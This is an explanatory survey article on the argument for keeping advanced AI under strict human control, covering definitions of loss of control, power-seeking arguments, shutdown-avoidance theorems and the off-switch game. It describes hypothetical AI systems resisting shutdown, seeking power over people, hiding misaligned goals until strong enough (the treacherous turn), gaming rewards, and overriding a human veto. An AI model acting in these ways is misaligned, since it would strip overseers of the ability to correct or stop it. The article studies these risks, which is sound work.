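# The case for keeping advanced AI under strict human control, and the worst outcomes it warns of

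## What control, containment and loss of control mean

The case for keeping advanced artificial intelligence (AI) under strict human control is an argument in the field of AI safety that people must keep the ability to direct, correct and stop any AI system, especially one more capable than its builders. Its proponents warn that people who lost control of such a system might never regain it. The worst outcomes they cite include human extinction and a permanent loss of humanity's say over its own future. The *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with advice from nominees of more than 30 countries and international organisations, found that some researchers think outcomes as extreme as extinction are plausible, while others argue that AI systems will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

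People disagree about the argument partly because the literature uses "control" and "loss of control" in several senses. Someone who accepts the argument under one meaning can reasonably reject it under another.

### Early warnings

People worried about machines taking control before computers existed. In 1863 the English writer Samuel Butler published a letter called "Darwin among the Machines" in a newspaper in Christchurch, New Zealand. He argued that machines were developing much faster than animals and that people would one day be to them what horses and dogs are to people. He wanted all machines destroyed. He later reworked the idea in his novel *Erewhon*. As Gruetzemacher (2026) points out in *AI Loss of Control Incident Management*, the machines in the novel never take control. But the mathematician Alan Turing cited the book in a 1951 talk, where he said that people should expect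 machines to take control at some stage.

Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics (the study of feedback and control in machines and animals), warned in 1960 that a machine might act too fast for its operators to intervene once they see something has gone wrong. He wrote that they should therefore be sure beforehand that the purpose they put into it is the one they really want.

I. J. Good, a statistician who had worked with Turing on wartime codebreaking, wrote the best-known passage on the subject in 1965. He argued that designing machines is an intellectual activity, so a machine that far surpassed people at every such activity could design even better machines. He called the result an "intelligence explosion". *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* (Burden et al., 2023) quotes his conclusion that the first ultraintelligent machine would be the last invention people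 need ever make, provided that it is "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control". The paper classes nearly all thinking on the subject before 2000 as extremely speculative.

### Agents, goals and containment

An AI agent is a system that chooses actions over many steps to reach a goal. An agent arranging a conference, for example, looks up venues, writes to them, compares the replies, pays a deposit and tries elsewhere if the first venue cancels, whereas a program that labels a photograph performs a single step. The *Singapore Consensus* (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026), a research agenda with more than 100 contributors from 13 countries, also defines an agent as working with little or no human oversight.

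"Goal" here means a result that a system's actions tend to bring about, by whatever route is available. The word doesn't imply that the system has wishes or feelings. The Safety Report by Bengio and colleagues defines related terms such as "deception" the same way, by a system's observable outputs and their effects, without assuming consciousness. It can be hard to tell which goal a system has. In one experiment the report describes, researchers trained an agent to collect a coin that always lay in the same spot, so "get the coin" and "go to that spot" produced identical behaviour throughout training. When the researchers moved the coin, the agent ignored it and went to the old spot.

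An aligned system pursues the goals that someone intended, and a misaligned one pursues different goals. Whether a system is aligned therefore depends on whose goals are meant. A system that raises a company's advertising income as intended is aligned with the company but may be badly misaligned with the people who see the advertisements. A *corrigible* system accepts correction, retraining and shutdown without resistance.

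Containment means limiting what an AI system can reach or affect, whatever its goals are, for instance by running it on a computer with no internet connection.

Suppose a chain of pharmacies buys two systems for ordering medicines. The first has learned to keep unsold stock low, which is close to what the chain wanted but not the same as keeping patients supplied. It is misaligned but contained, because it can only print a list of suggested orders, which a pharmacist reads and amends. The second has exactly the goal the chain intended, but it is uncontained, because it places orders and pays for them from the company's account with nobody checking. The two may serve patients equally well on an ordinary day, but the first causes problems when the pharmacist gets busy and starts approving the list unread, and the second does when an update changes its goal and no one is checking.

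Uuk, Koivula and colleagues (2026) write in *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* that alignment with the developers is sufficient for control but not necessary, because safety measures might still keep an unaligned system under control. But perfect alignment with the developers guarantees only that they control the system, and whether anyone else does too depends on the developers.

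*On Controllability of AI* (Yampolskiy, 2020) sorts the available methods in a similar way. Capability control, which includes containment and off switches, limits the harm a system can do. Motivational control tries to build a system that has no harmful goals. Yampolskiy reports general agreement that capability control is at best a temporary measure against a superintelligence, which the philosopher Nick Bostrom defined as a system far better than the best humans at nearly every intellectual task.

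Gruetzemacher uses "containment" differently, to mean an emergency step taken after a system has already escaped control. This step halts the incident by cutting off the computers, networks or power the system depends on. A system contained in this sense may still exist somewhere, but it cannot operate freely.

### Four kinds of control

The sense of control that matters most to this debate is people's ability to direct, correct and stop an AI system. In the *Singapore Consensus*, Bengio and colleagues use the word to mean monitoring a finished system and intervening where necessary. *Impossibility Results in AI* (2021) gives a more abstract definition, in which A controls B if A can influence B to bring about the states of the world that A desires. The paper adds that such control does not guarantee safety, since people often make unsafe choices themselves.

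Yampolskiy gives four answers to how closely a controlled system should follow an order, and illustrates them with a passenger in a self-driving car who says "Please stop the car!"

Under *explicit* control, a car told to stop does so at once, even in the middle of the motorway, because the system takes the words almost literally. Under *implicit* control, it applies some common sense and pulls over at the first safe place, perhaps the hard shoulder. Under what Yampolskiy calls *aligned* control, it uses a model of the passenger to infer that she probably needs a toilet, and drives on to the next rest stop. Uuk and colleagues rename this *intention-based* control to distinguish it from alignment in general. Under *delegated* control, the passenger doesn't have to say anything. The car stops at a gym because the system has calculated that a workout would do her good.

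At each step the outcome depends less on the passenger's words and more on the system's judgement. Literal obedience is dangerous, as in the motorway example, and sometimes impossible, because no system can fully obey the order "Disobey my orders." At the last step, delegated control, Yampolskiy says the AI is in charge, even if it is friendly and the passenger enjoys the gym. He concludes that whether humanity keeps control or hands it over, it cannot have both control and safety.

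That conclusion is strongest for a single system that people must govern in one way permanently. In practice, they can mix kinds of control. The owner of the car might want it to interpret nearly everything she says, but also want a red handle that always stops it. She would then use intention-based control for most of the drive and explicit control for the handle. Much of the argument for strict control depends on whether the handle would still work on a system much cleverer than its owner.

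*Impossibility Results in AI* uses "strict" control as another name for explicit control, in which the system obeys orders literally. Yampolskiy himself calls a machine that precisely follows orders a naïve first idea of a solution, and people who want advanced AI under strict human control need not want such a machine. They want humans to keep the power to correct and stop the system, however freely it interprets everyday requests.

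### When control counts as lost

There is no agreed definition of loss of control. Stix, Hallensleben and colleagues (2025), of the AI safety organisation Apollo Research, searched the literature for one and found definitions that differ on several points. Some authors tie loss of control to superintelligence, while the computer scientist Stuart Russell requires only a "sufficiently capable machine". Definitions also differ on whether control or oversight is lost. The most consequential difference is over whether control can be regained.

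In the Safety Report, Bengio and colleagues define loss of control as a situation in which one or more general-purpose AI systems operate outside anyone's control and regaining control is either extremely costly or impossible. The report's glossary has a slightly different test, "no clear path to regaining control", a phrase Bengio and colleagues also use in the *Singapore Consensus*. The two tests can give different results. Suppose engineers know exactly how to stop a runaway system, but the only way is to switch off a continent's electricity for a month. This would count as loss of control under the first test because regaining control would be extremely costly, but arguably not under the second, because the engineers have a clear path to regaining it.

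The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which guides developers in meeting the EU's AI Act, sets a lower threshold for loss of control. It lists loss of control as one of four systemic risks that developers must assess and mitigate. Stix and colleagues read the Code as not necessarily implying that the loss is irreversible. If an agent escaped its operator's control and engineers easily shut it down three days later, the incident could therefore count as loss of control under the Code, but it would not under the other two documents.

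A regulator who wants to hear about small failures before they turn into large ones has a reason to define loss of control broadly, while a scientific panel assessing the most severe risks has a reason to define it narrowly. Readers can go wrong when they carry a claim from one definition to the other, and treat evidence of small failures as evidence that systems can escape for good. Stix and colleagues share this worry, which they call "crying wolf". One of their examples is a bill by the US senators Josh Hawley and Richard Blumenthal, whose definition lists first a system that behaves contrary to its instructions or programming. Read literally, that would include many ordinary software faults.

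Gruetzemacher adopts the Safety Report's wording but separates cases where regaining control is extremely costly from cases where it is impossible. There is still an emergency to manage in the first case, but in the second no response will help, and only work done beforehand is useful. He also notes that an impossible recovery would not always mean extinction, because people might survive indefinitely in a world they could no longer change.

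The definitions also differ over how control is lost. In *active* loss of control, AI systems evade or oppose human oversight. They may do so because they are misaligned or because someone designed or instructed them to. In *passive* loss of control, firms and governments hand over one decision after another, because competitors are doing so or because the systems have performed well, until the decisions are too many or too opaque for people to oversee, even though the systems don't resist oversight. The Safety Report's main chapter on loss of control covers only the active kind, while the *Singapore Consensus* includes both.

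A bank that lets software approve its loans illustrates passive loss of control. In the first year, staff check every decision. Ten years later, the staff who understood the decisions have retired, and nobody at the bank can explain why it lends to one applicant and rejects another. Staff can still switch the software off, but the bank would have to close if they did. A reliable means of shutdown therefore helps a great deal against active loss of control but very little against the passive kind.

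Gruetzemacher similarly distinguishes "adversarial" from "accidental" loss of control, though his accidental category is broader than passive loss of control. It includes many AI systems interacting too fast for people to step in, which can happen without anyone deciding to hand over control.

### Apollo's grid

Stix and colleagues arranged cases of loss of control on a grid with two axes instead of choosing one definition. Severity is how many people an event affects and how badly. Persistence is how hard it is to interrupt the harm. They placed twelve concrete scenarios from the literature on the grid, using economic impact as a stand-in for both severity and persistence, and derived three degrees of loss of control from the result.

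| Degree | Severity and persistence | An invented case |
|---|---|---|
| Deviation | Some harm or inconvenience, fairly easy to contain | An airline's booking agent, set to cut the cost of refunds, cancels several hundred valid tickets. Staff withdraw its access the same afternoon and repay the passengers. |
| Bounded loss of control | Great damage, difficult and perhaps very costly to contain, but possible | A system that runs deliveries to a country's hospitals keeps operating after its managers order it to stop. They need five weeks to replace it, and patients die for want of medicines. |
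| Strict loss of control | Maximal and permanent, as in human extinction | Systems that run most of the world's industry stop responding to human orders and turn land and energy to other ends. Nobody ever manages to stop them, and in time no people are left. |

Deviation, the first degree, covers events below the economic threshold that the US Department of Homeland Security and other agencies use to identify national-level events. The other boundaries between degrees are looser. The axes use an arbitrary scale from 0 to 100, and Stix and colleagues say that none of their lines is exact.

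The grid is useful mainly because it lets two people specify how differently they use the term "loss of control". An engineer who reports deviations every week and a philosopher who writes about extinction can both use it for events that have almost nothing in common. But the grid has gaps. A harmless program that copied itself from server to server and could never be fully removed would be very persistent but not at all severe, so none of the three degrees fits it well. A more serious omission is human disempowerment, the loss of people's meaningful influence over their own future, which Stix and colleagues leave out of their study because they consider it too uncertain. Many proponents of strict control fear disempowerment about as much as extinction.

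### Control as the ability to set and reach goals

The definitions so far are all about losing control *of AI systems*. Chin, Chiodo and colleagues (2026), in *Reframing AI Loss of Control*, think this is the wrong starting point. They complain that people who write about loss of control rarely say what control is and tend to assume that what matters is the power to constrain a machine. They start instead with what people want to achieve. They define control as the ability to choose goals and dependably reach them, where the goals are achievable but would not have come about anyway. A goal is a state of the world, or a set of such states, that someone desires. They give the example of a farmer who has a fine harvest but still goes hungry because he cannot cook.

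Chin and colleagues name four things that anyone needs to be in control, which a town's water supply can illustrate. First, the town council must be able to set goals and revise them when circumstances change. Second, there must be a working control loop, with instruments that measure the pressure in the pipes, somebody or something that decides how to respond, and pumps that carry out the decision. Third, the system must have enough capacity to cope with disturbances such as a drought or a burst main, which the paper calls "requisite variety", a borrowed term. Fourth, the parts must work towards roughly the same goals, so that the department that saves money on maintenance does not undermine the one that keeps the water running.

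Suppose the council now hands the pumps to a modest scheduling program and dismisses the engineers who used to run them. The program is not superintelligent and has no tendency to resist anyone. When it fails in a hard frost, the town loses its water because nobody left there knows how to work the pumps by hand. Yet the council has complete control over the AI in the usual sense, since it can switch the program off whenever it likes.

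From this, Chin and colleagues conclude that people can lose control through AI systems far below superintelligence, and that the potential for this has existed for a long time. The AI doesn't have to gain the control that people lose; it only has to disrupt theirs. Control in this sense also comes in degrees, and depends on who holds it and at what level. The town has lost control of its pumps, but may still control its water supply if it can send for tankers. The company that sold the program may be in full control of everything the company cares about. Humanity might therefore, in principle, stay in control of what matters to it without directly controlling every AI system.

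One objection is that the definition covers too much. Even without the program, the frost might have burst the same pipes, and the town would still have lost control of its water. A concept that applies equally to bad weather and a hostile superintelligence cannot by itself explain why AI would be especially dangerous or why a loss of control would be permanent. Chin and colleagues would probably accept the first half of this. They offer their account as a tool for tracing how harm happens, for use alongside the existing definitions.

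They do question a step in the case for strict control that often goes unstated. They observe that writers on the subject frequently imply that losing control of AI systems leads to losing the ability to shape the world, when it is not always clear how that would happen concretely. They are right that these are two claims, and anyone who argues that an escaped machine would lead to a ruined future should explain the steps in between.

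### Catastrophic and existential harm

A catastrophic risk is a risk of very large harm from which humanity might still recover. An existential catastrophe is extinction, or some other permanent and drastic loss of humanity's future potential. The second term comes from Bostrom, whose 2002 definition, as Yampolskiy quotes it, covers any event that permanently extinguishes intelligent life originating on Earth or destroys part of its potential. The philosopher Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe in *The Precipice* (2020) as the destruction of humanity's long-term potential.

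Both definitions depend mainly on permanence. A war that killed half of all people would be among the worst events in history, but it would not be existential if the survivors rebuilt. A world in which nobody died violently and everyone was well fed, but people could never again choose their rulers or change how they lived, would be existential on most readings. This ranking follows from counting everything humanity might still become, though some will find it perverse. People who give less weight to the distant future will care less about where the line falls.

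Apollo's degrees of loss of control fit these terms fairly well. The worst cases of bounded loss of control are catastrophic, and strict loss of control is existential. But loss of control and catastrophe can each happen without the other. Yampolskiy acknowledges that losing control to AI need not mean existential risk, since a superintelligence that made every decision might decide well. A government could also cause a catastrophe with AI systems that obeyed it perfectly, by using them to make its rule permanent.

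## The argument for strict control and its premises

Anyone who argues for strict control has to explain why losing control of AI systems would lead to catastrophe. The usual explanation is that a capable system with almost any goal would do better with more power, and would have to take much of that power from people. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a survey for philosophers, Bales, D'Alessandro and Kirk-Giannini (2024) call this the Problem of Power-Seeking and divide it into four questions: why AI systems might seek power, why they might get it, why that could end in catastrophe, and why anyone would build such systems.

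The philosopher Joe Carlsmith set out the argument step by step in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?* (2022). The first six claims below are his, as Thorstad (2026) restates them in *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking*, without Carlsmith's deadline of 2070. The seventh is the conclusion that proponents of strict control draw.

1. It will become possible and affordable to build AI systems that plan and act for themselves and are powerful enough to matter.
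2. Companies and governments will have strong incentives to build them.
3. Aligned systems of this kind will be much harder to build than misaligned ones that still look worth using.
4. Some of the misaligned systems will seek power over people.
5. They will gain so much of it that humanity as a whole loses its power for good.
6. That would be an existential catastrophe.
7. People should therefore keep the ability to correct and stop such systems, at least until they can verify that a system's goals are safe.

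Each claim assumes the ones before it. If each of the first six has an 80 per cent chance of being true, given those before it, the chance of a catastrophe by this route is about 26 per cent. The conclusion also needs two assumptions that are not on the list: that people's attempts at correction would work, and that the reduction in risk from keeping control would outweigh the drawbacks.

Bales and colleagues point out that a dangerous AI system would only need great skill at tasks that bring power, such as spreading misinformation, playing the stock market or designing weapons. AI systems could also gain power through their numbers, since software is easy to copy, or because people handed it to them, as an army might hand over control of its drones. Competing companies and governments would have an incentive to hurry, and some people would ignore the danger however good the evidence was.

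One objection is that people design these systems and can choose to make them safe, especially since a catastrophe would be bad for business. Bales and colleagues find this reasonable in principle, but it works only if developers can foresee how a system will misbehave before they release it.

### Intelligence and goals

Bostrom's *orthogonality thesis* holds that almost any level of intelligence can go with almost any final goal, meaning something a system pursues for its own sake. It implies that a machine could be clever enough to outwit everyone and still pursue something monstrous. Bostrom uses "intelligence" narrowly, for skill at finding the best means to an end. This kind of skill is separate from the goal it serves. If programmers reverse the sign of a chess program's scoring, for example, the program will use the same skill to lose as fast as it can.

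The thesis is only about what is possible. The reasons to think bad goals are likely come from how developers train AI systems. In reinforcement learning, they let a system try a task without telling it how, score the result, and adjust the system so that it scores better next time. Bales and colleagues describe two ways this can go wrong. First, developers may reward the wrong thing. One system earned points in a boat-racing game by steering in circles instead of winning the race. Second, the system may learn a goal that matches the intended one only in training, as the coin-collecting agent did. Another system learned to collect apples and avoid monsters, picking up shields for protection, and kept collecting shields in places that had no monsters.

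Thorstad, a philosopher and critic of the argument, thinks these failures are far too small to support it. A system that cared slightly too much about people drinking green tea would be misaligned but would put nobody in danger. To cause a catastrophe, a system would have to care far too little about human disempowerment, or value something else so much that it outweighed everything people stood to lose. In Russell's example of how this might happen, a superintelligent system told to cure cancer as quickly as possible gives everyone tumours, because this is the fastest way to test treatments.

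Thorstad thinks the example assumes a machine with a primitive understanding of instructions, and that language models already understand them much better. He gave OpenAI's model GPT-4o the same task and asked whether it would consider infecting everyone with tumours. It refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that a model can recognise the right answer, but much weaker evidence about what a more capable agent would do over months of unsupervised work, since what a system says it would do may not match what it does. Still, Thorstad is right that the examples of stray boats and surplus shields show that goals go wrong, but not that they go wrong by as much as the argument requires.

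The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon object to how the argument uses the word "intelligence". According to Bales and colleagues, Müller and Cannon accept that skill at finding means might serve any goal. But they argue that an AI system would threaten humanity only if it had a richer, general intelligence, including the ability to reflect on its goals and change them. Such a system would seek rational and ethical coherence, so it might not keep an arbitrary goal such as making as many paperclips as possible.

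*Is the argument that AI is an xrisk valid?*, a LessWrong post introducing a paper, reduces the case for existential risk to two premises. The first is that superintelligence is possible and would be out of human control. The second is the orthogonality thesis. If "superintelligence" in the first premise refers to general intelligence, but the orthogonality thesis is true only of skill at finding ways to achieve a goal, the conclusion doesn't follow.

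Bales and colleagues answer that people with general intelligence have threatened large parts of humanity without first examining and reforming their aims, so it is unclear why AI systems would be different. A system could also be excellent at ethical reasoning and not act on it, just as an expert in tax law can cheat on her taxes. And a system that never questioned its goals might still be dangerous if it planned well enough in hacking, persuasion and strategy. Müller and Cannon need to show that no such system could escape human control, and they can't show this from a definition of intelligence because it depends on what the systems can do.

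### Why power helps with most goals

An instrumental goal is something a system seeks because it helps achieve another goal. In 2008 the computer scientist Steve Omohundro argued that systems built for very different purposes would tend to share some instrumental goals, including self-preservation. Bostrom generalized the idea in 2012 as the *instrumental convergence thesis*. Many intelligent agents are likely to pursue certain instrumental goals, because achieving them would raise an agent's chances of success across a wide range of final goals and situations.

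Suppose one AI system's goal is to prove theorems, another's is to breed disease-resistant wheat, and a third's is to find every recording by a forgotten singer. None of them can pursue its goal if someone switches it off. As Russell puts it, you can't fetch the coffee if you're dead. All three would also do better with money. The theorem-prover could rent more computers, the wheat-breeder could buy more land, and the collector could outbid other collectors. Each would also do better at its current goal if nobody could change that goal, because a wheat-breeder retrained to breed roses would stop breeding wheat.

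The argument for strict control doesn't depend on AI having a drive to survive. A system indifferent to its own existence would still have a reason to keep running if it had work left to do and planned far enough ahead. The computer scientist Yann LeCun has argued that intelligence doesn't bring a survival drive with it, since animals have one because evolution favoured those that stayed alive, and machines have no such history. He is probably right, and his point counts against anyone who treats self-preservation as automatic, because a system might be very capable without planning that far ahead.

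The thesis has exceptions. A system whose goal was to do nothing would have little use for money. The legal scholar Peter Salib argues that a system might avoid improving itself because it might be unable to control the goals of its improved successor. The philosopher Dmitri Gallow examined the proposed instrumental goals and found only some plausibly convergent.

Thorstad's more basic objection is that Bostrom's thesis combines the claim that certain things would help agents achieve their goals with the claim that agents are likely to pursue them. Money would help Thorstad with many of his goals, but he writes that he would not rob a bank even if he could get away with it, because he also values fairness, the rule of law and other people's welfare. The argument for catastrophe needs a much stronger claim than either, that many intelligent agents would pursue power so far that their success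 would permanently disempower humanity. Very few people want that much power, and most find the idea of ruling the world unappealing.

A defender can reply that people hold back because they care about those they would harm, and a misaligned system might not. That is fair, but it changes the argument. Instrumental convergence was supposed to make power-seeking likely whatever a system's goals were, while this reply assumes that the system cares very little about people. Bales and colleagues, crediting the AI researcher Ben Goertzel, make the related point that the argument depends on whether power would be useful for the goals that future systems actually have. Those goals won't be a random sample of all possible goals, because human intentions, training data and technical limits will constrain them.

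Both theses also assume that AI systems will have goals. Carlsmith expects this because goals are useful for complex tasks, so developers may build them in deliberately or produce them by accident in training. Others appeal to coherence. An agent that would pay to swap tea for coffee, coffee for juice, and juice for tea would lose money every time it completed the cycle. An agent that avoids all such traps, they argue, must act as though it were maximising a single quantity. Bales and colleagues report that some philosophers dispute this step. The engineer Eric Drexler argues that developers could and should build advanced AI systems that have no goals in this sense.

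### What the power-seeking theorems prove

LeCun and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador had suggested that the worry about power-seeking comes only from imagining machines as people. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) examined this suggestion in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* and gave a mathematical proof of the result in the title.

Suppose a machine can either let someone shut it down, which leads to one permanent outcome, or stay on and choose among three other permanent outcomes. Its goal consists of a score for each of the four outcomes, and it always chooses the outcome with the highest score. If the scores are random numbers between 0 and 1, each outcome is equally likely to score highest, so staying on is best in three cases out of four. If staying on led to 99 outcomes, it would be best in 99 cases out of 100.

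The theorems cover more than random scores. Any four different scores, such as 9, 5, 4 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 9 in six of them, and one of the other outcomes gets it in the remaining 18. So even if a goal favours shutdown, most rearrangements of it favour staying on. Turner and colleagues call the set of all rearrangements of a goal an orbit. When they write that "most" goals favour one action over another, they mean that in every orbit, at least as many goals favour the first action as favour the second.

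Their general setting is a Markov decision process, a standard model in which an agent moves between states and receives a reward that depends on the state it is in. A policy is a rule for choosing actions, and an optimal policy is one that collects as much reward as possible. They define the power of a state as how well an agent could do from there, averaged over many possible goals:

POWER(s, γ) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s, γ) − R(s)]

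Here V* is the most reward the agent can collect starting from state s. The formula subtracts R(s), the reward for being in s, because the agent is already there and can no longer influence it. E is the average over possible reward functions. The discount rate γ, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much later rewards count, and the fraction at the front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1. If rewards are random numbers between 0 and 1, shutdown has a power of 1/2, the average of one draw. A state that gives the agent the better of two permanent outcomes has a power of 2/3, and one that gives it the best of three has a power of 3/4.

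The theorem about shutdown concerns agents that maximise their average reward in the long run. For most reward functions, such agents don't end up in any given state that they could stay in for ever. Programmers usually represent shutdown as a single state with no exit, so these agents tend to avoid it. Turner and colleagues give the example of the video game Pac-Man, which ends when a ghost catches the player. A player who stays alive can still reach thousands of other states, so most reward functions favour staying alive, even though most of them don't resemble the game's real scoring.

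The proof doesn't depend on instincts or feelings, so it is a good answer to the charge of imagining machines as people. Turner and colleagues acknowledge, however, that it applies only to optimal policies in finite environments, while trained systems are rarely optimal and usually observe only part of their surroundings. They believe the main conclusions will carry over to such systems, but they haven't proved it. They also conjecture that optimal agents which give great weight to the future will tend to accumulate resources at the expense of other agents. This conjecture matters most to the argument for strict control, but they acknowledge that they don't yet formally understand whether or when power-seeking would disempower others.

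### What the theorems leave open about trained systems

A trained system acts on the goals it has, and Thorstad objects that we learn little about what it will do by rearranging those goals. If a machine gives shutdown a score of 9, it will shut down, even though 18 of the 24 rearrangements favour staying on. The count would be useful if a small change in the design could just as easily have produced any of the other arrangements, but developers don't choose rewards at random. Turner and colleagues accept that designers usually try to specify a good reward function, but add that it may be hard to find one that doesn't encourage harmful power-seeking.

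Thorstad also uses the counting method against itself. Suppose engineers replace the single shutdown state with a large network of harmless states, which he calls Dreamland. The machine can move around inside Dreamland but never leave. In the small case above, the engineers might replace shutdown with 12 different sleep modes. Now 12 of the 15 possible outcomes are in Dreamland, so with random scores the machine should go there four times out of five.

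If adding the 12 sleep modes would work, the danger that Turner and colleagues identified has an easy fix. If it wouldn't, because any sophisticated machine would treat the modes as practically the same, then nobody can conclude much from counting shutdown as only one outcome. A defender might reply, rightly it seems, that the outcomes open to a running machine differ in ways that matter to its goals, while the sleep modes don't. But deciding which differences matter requires knowing something about the machine's goals, and the theorems were attractive because they seemed not to require that knowledge.

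A machine that resisted shutdown might still have no interest in ruling people. Turner and colleagues define an agent as more powerful when it is better placed to achieve its goals, whatever they are. Thorstad points out that an agent could seek power in this sense to benefit humanity or save the whales. Gallow finds that superintelligent agents may tend to keep their options open, but he argues that disempowering people might close off options, for example by leaving fewer agents to interact with. Bales and colleagues caution that Gallow's negative results assume an AI system's desires are a random sample of all possible desires, which is doubtful whether the conclusion is reassuring or alarming.

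The theorems therefore give a reason to expect that a very capable planner with an arbitrary goal would avoid shutdown. They are much less informative about systems that developers have trained to be helpful and to accept being turned off. Experiments cannot yet fill this gap, so the argument about the most capable systems still rests largely on theory. Uuk and colleagues write that their review of the experimental evidence neither replaces nor disqualifies the theoretical argument, because dangerous behaviour might appear only in systems more capable than those researchers have tested.

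### From power to catastrophe

AI systems could also gain a great deal of power without disempowering humanity. Bales observes in *AI Takeover and Human Disempowerment* that much of the discussion is meant to show only that AI systems might seize vast power, and that proponents still need to show that people would lose power as a result.

Some writers answer this by defining a "capable" AI system as one that would succeed in disempowering humanity if it tried. By that definition, a capable system that tries will succeed, but the difficulty is then whether people will ever build such a system.

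*Some economics of artificial superintelligence* (2025) treats the outcome as a matter of bargaining strength. It regards a misaligned superintelligence as likely, but argues that misalignment and a vast difference in strength do not guarantee catastrophe. The paper considers a series of cases in which people's position gets weaker. In the first, people can credibly punish the system. In the second, the system is too strong to punish but competes with rivals for what people produce. In the third, it has no rivals, and in the last and bleakest, it also has no long-term stake in humanity's future. A proponent of strict control has to explain why the world would end up near the bleak end of this range.

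Carlsmith allows that much less would be at stake if the systems in charge decided well, which Yampolskiy also thought possible. Most proponents of strict control don't expect that, and many people would object to losing control of the future even if it turned out well.

Philosophers have challenged nearly every step of the argument. In an abstract for MINT Lab's *Workshop on Catastrophic AI Risk*, Kirk-Giannini acknowledges that recent work disputes its foundational assumptions but concludes that there is still cause for serious concern. That seems fair, since none of the objections rules out a dangerous power-seeking system, though the positive arguments don't show that one is likely.

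### The off-switch game

If a machine has a fixed goal and plans well, its off switch is an obstacle to that goal. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) argued in *The Off-Switch Game* that a machine would have a reason to leave the switch alone if its goal were to give a person what she values and it were unsure what that is.

Suppose such a machine looks after a vineyard and is considering pulling up a row of old vines. Pulling them up is worth 10 to the owner if she wants them gone and −10 if she is attached to them. The machine puts the chance that she wants them gone at 60 per cent. It can act at once, switch itself off, or tell her its plan and wait while she decides whether to press the off switch.

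If it acts at once, the expected value is 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. If it switches itself off, the value is 0. If it waits, the owner decides. She knows what the vines mean to her, so she lets it go ahead when the value is 10 and stops it when the value would be −10. Waiting is worth 0.6 × 10 + 0.4 × 0 = 6.

Deferring to the owner gains 4 over the next best choice, which is the expected loss that her veto prevents (0.4 × 10). Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove more generally that if the owner is rational, a machine of this kind never does worse by deferring. It does strictly better whenever it thinks its action could be either good or bad for her.

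The machine gains by waiting because the owner's decision gives it information. She presses the switch only when the action would be bad for her. If lightning cut the power half the time, whether or not pulling up the vines was a good idea, waiting would be worth only 1, and the machine would do better to act at once. A machine that treats a person's intervention as random, like lightning, therefore has no reason to wait for it.

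The incentive to defer depends on the machine being uncertain and the person being reliable. The table uses the same vineyard but varies how confident the machine is that the owner wants the vines gone. In the last column, the owner makes the wrong decision one time in ten.

| Machine's confidence | Value of acting at once | Value of waiting if the owner never errs | Value of waiting if she errs one time in ten |
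|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | 2 | 6 | 5 |
| 95 per cent | 9 | 9.5 | 8.5 |
| 100 per cent | 10 | 10 | 9 |

A machine that is certain gains nothing by waiting, even for a perfect owner, and loses by waiting for one who makes mistakes. A machine that is 95 per cent confident would wait for the perfect owner but not for the fallible one. When the stakes are equal on both sides, as they are here, waiting is worthwhile only if the owner errs less often than the machine expects to err on its own.

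This is awkward for anyone hoping to rely on the game to control a superintelligence. As machines get better at working out what people want, they can be more confident, and they will tolerate fewer human mistakes. A machine that was right 999 times in 1,000 would override an owner who was right 99 times in 100, for her benefit. Sometimes people would want this. For example, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues say that a self-driving car taking a toddler to preschool should not offer the child a big red off switch. But an adult may seem like a toddler to a much more capable machine, and the machine could be wrong about which of them is mistaken.

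Designers can't solve this by making the machine as unsure as possible. In the model, a machine that is more uncertain than the evidence warrants produces less value, and the loss grows with the number of actions it can choose from. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues conclude that a machine will be hard to correct if it is overconfident and ineffective if it is underconfident.

Later work relaxed some of the game's assumptions. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) calls the original assumptions about belief and human error typically unrealistic, and works out what the machine would do for any pattern of belief and human irrationality. In *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon (2025) modelled a person with limited reasoning ability. They confirmed that a machine will leave its off switch alone only if it is uncertain what the person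 values.

The game also assumes that the owner's decision is the machine's only source of information. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that a machine with other sources might disable the switch, find out what it needed to know and then decide for itself. More seriously, the game assumes that the machine is trying to benefit the person from the start. Uncertainty about what people value gives the wheat-breeder no reason to let them switch it off, because it cares only about wheat. Developers might aim to build the kind of machine the game describes, but they can't count on getting it by default.

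### Corrigibility and error correction

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues try to make a system corrigible, meaning that it accepts correction and shutdown, by making it unsure of its goal. In 2015 the AI researcher Nate Soares and colleagues instead looked for a change to a system's goal that would make it accept being switched off but otherwise leave its behaviour unchanged. According to Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, the best result of this approach was a machine indifferent between disabling its off switch and switching itself off. Such a machine isn't much use to an owner who wants it to work and also to stop when told. D'Alessandro and Kirk‐Giannini's companion survey on approaches to safety, *Artificial Intelligence* (2025), still lists corrigibility as a field of research.

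The strongest reason to keep the power to correct AI systems may be that nobody can yet verify what goals a capable system has. Tests cover only the situations that testers think of. The system that collected shields, for example, would have looked fine in any test that included monsters. Inspecting a system's internal workings doesn't settle the question either. Even Thorstad accepts that current systems are difficult to interpret and that a system with misaligned goals may have an incentive to hide them. Bostrom's treacherous turn, in which a system cooperates only until it is strong enough to stop, is the extreme case. Developers will therefore sometimes be wrong about the systems they release, so they need to be able to fix them afterwards.

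This error-correction argument assumes much less than the seven-step one. It is enough that some misalignment will arise and escape detection, which Thorstad accepts. The argument doesn't assume that AI systems will probably seek power, or that misalignment will be severe. Similarly, drug regulators keep the power to withdraw a medicine that has passed its trials, even though they don't believe most medicines are dangerous. The argument also applies to systems with excellent goals. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues note that a machine could know exactly what people value and still cause a disaster because it didn't know something those people knew.

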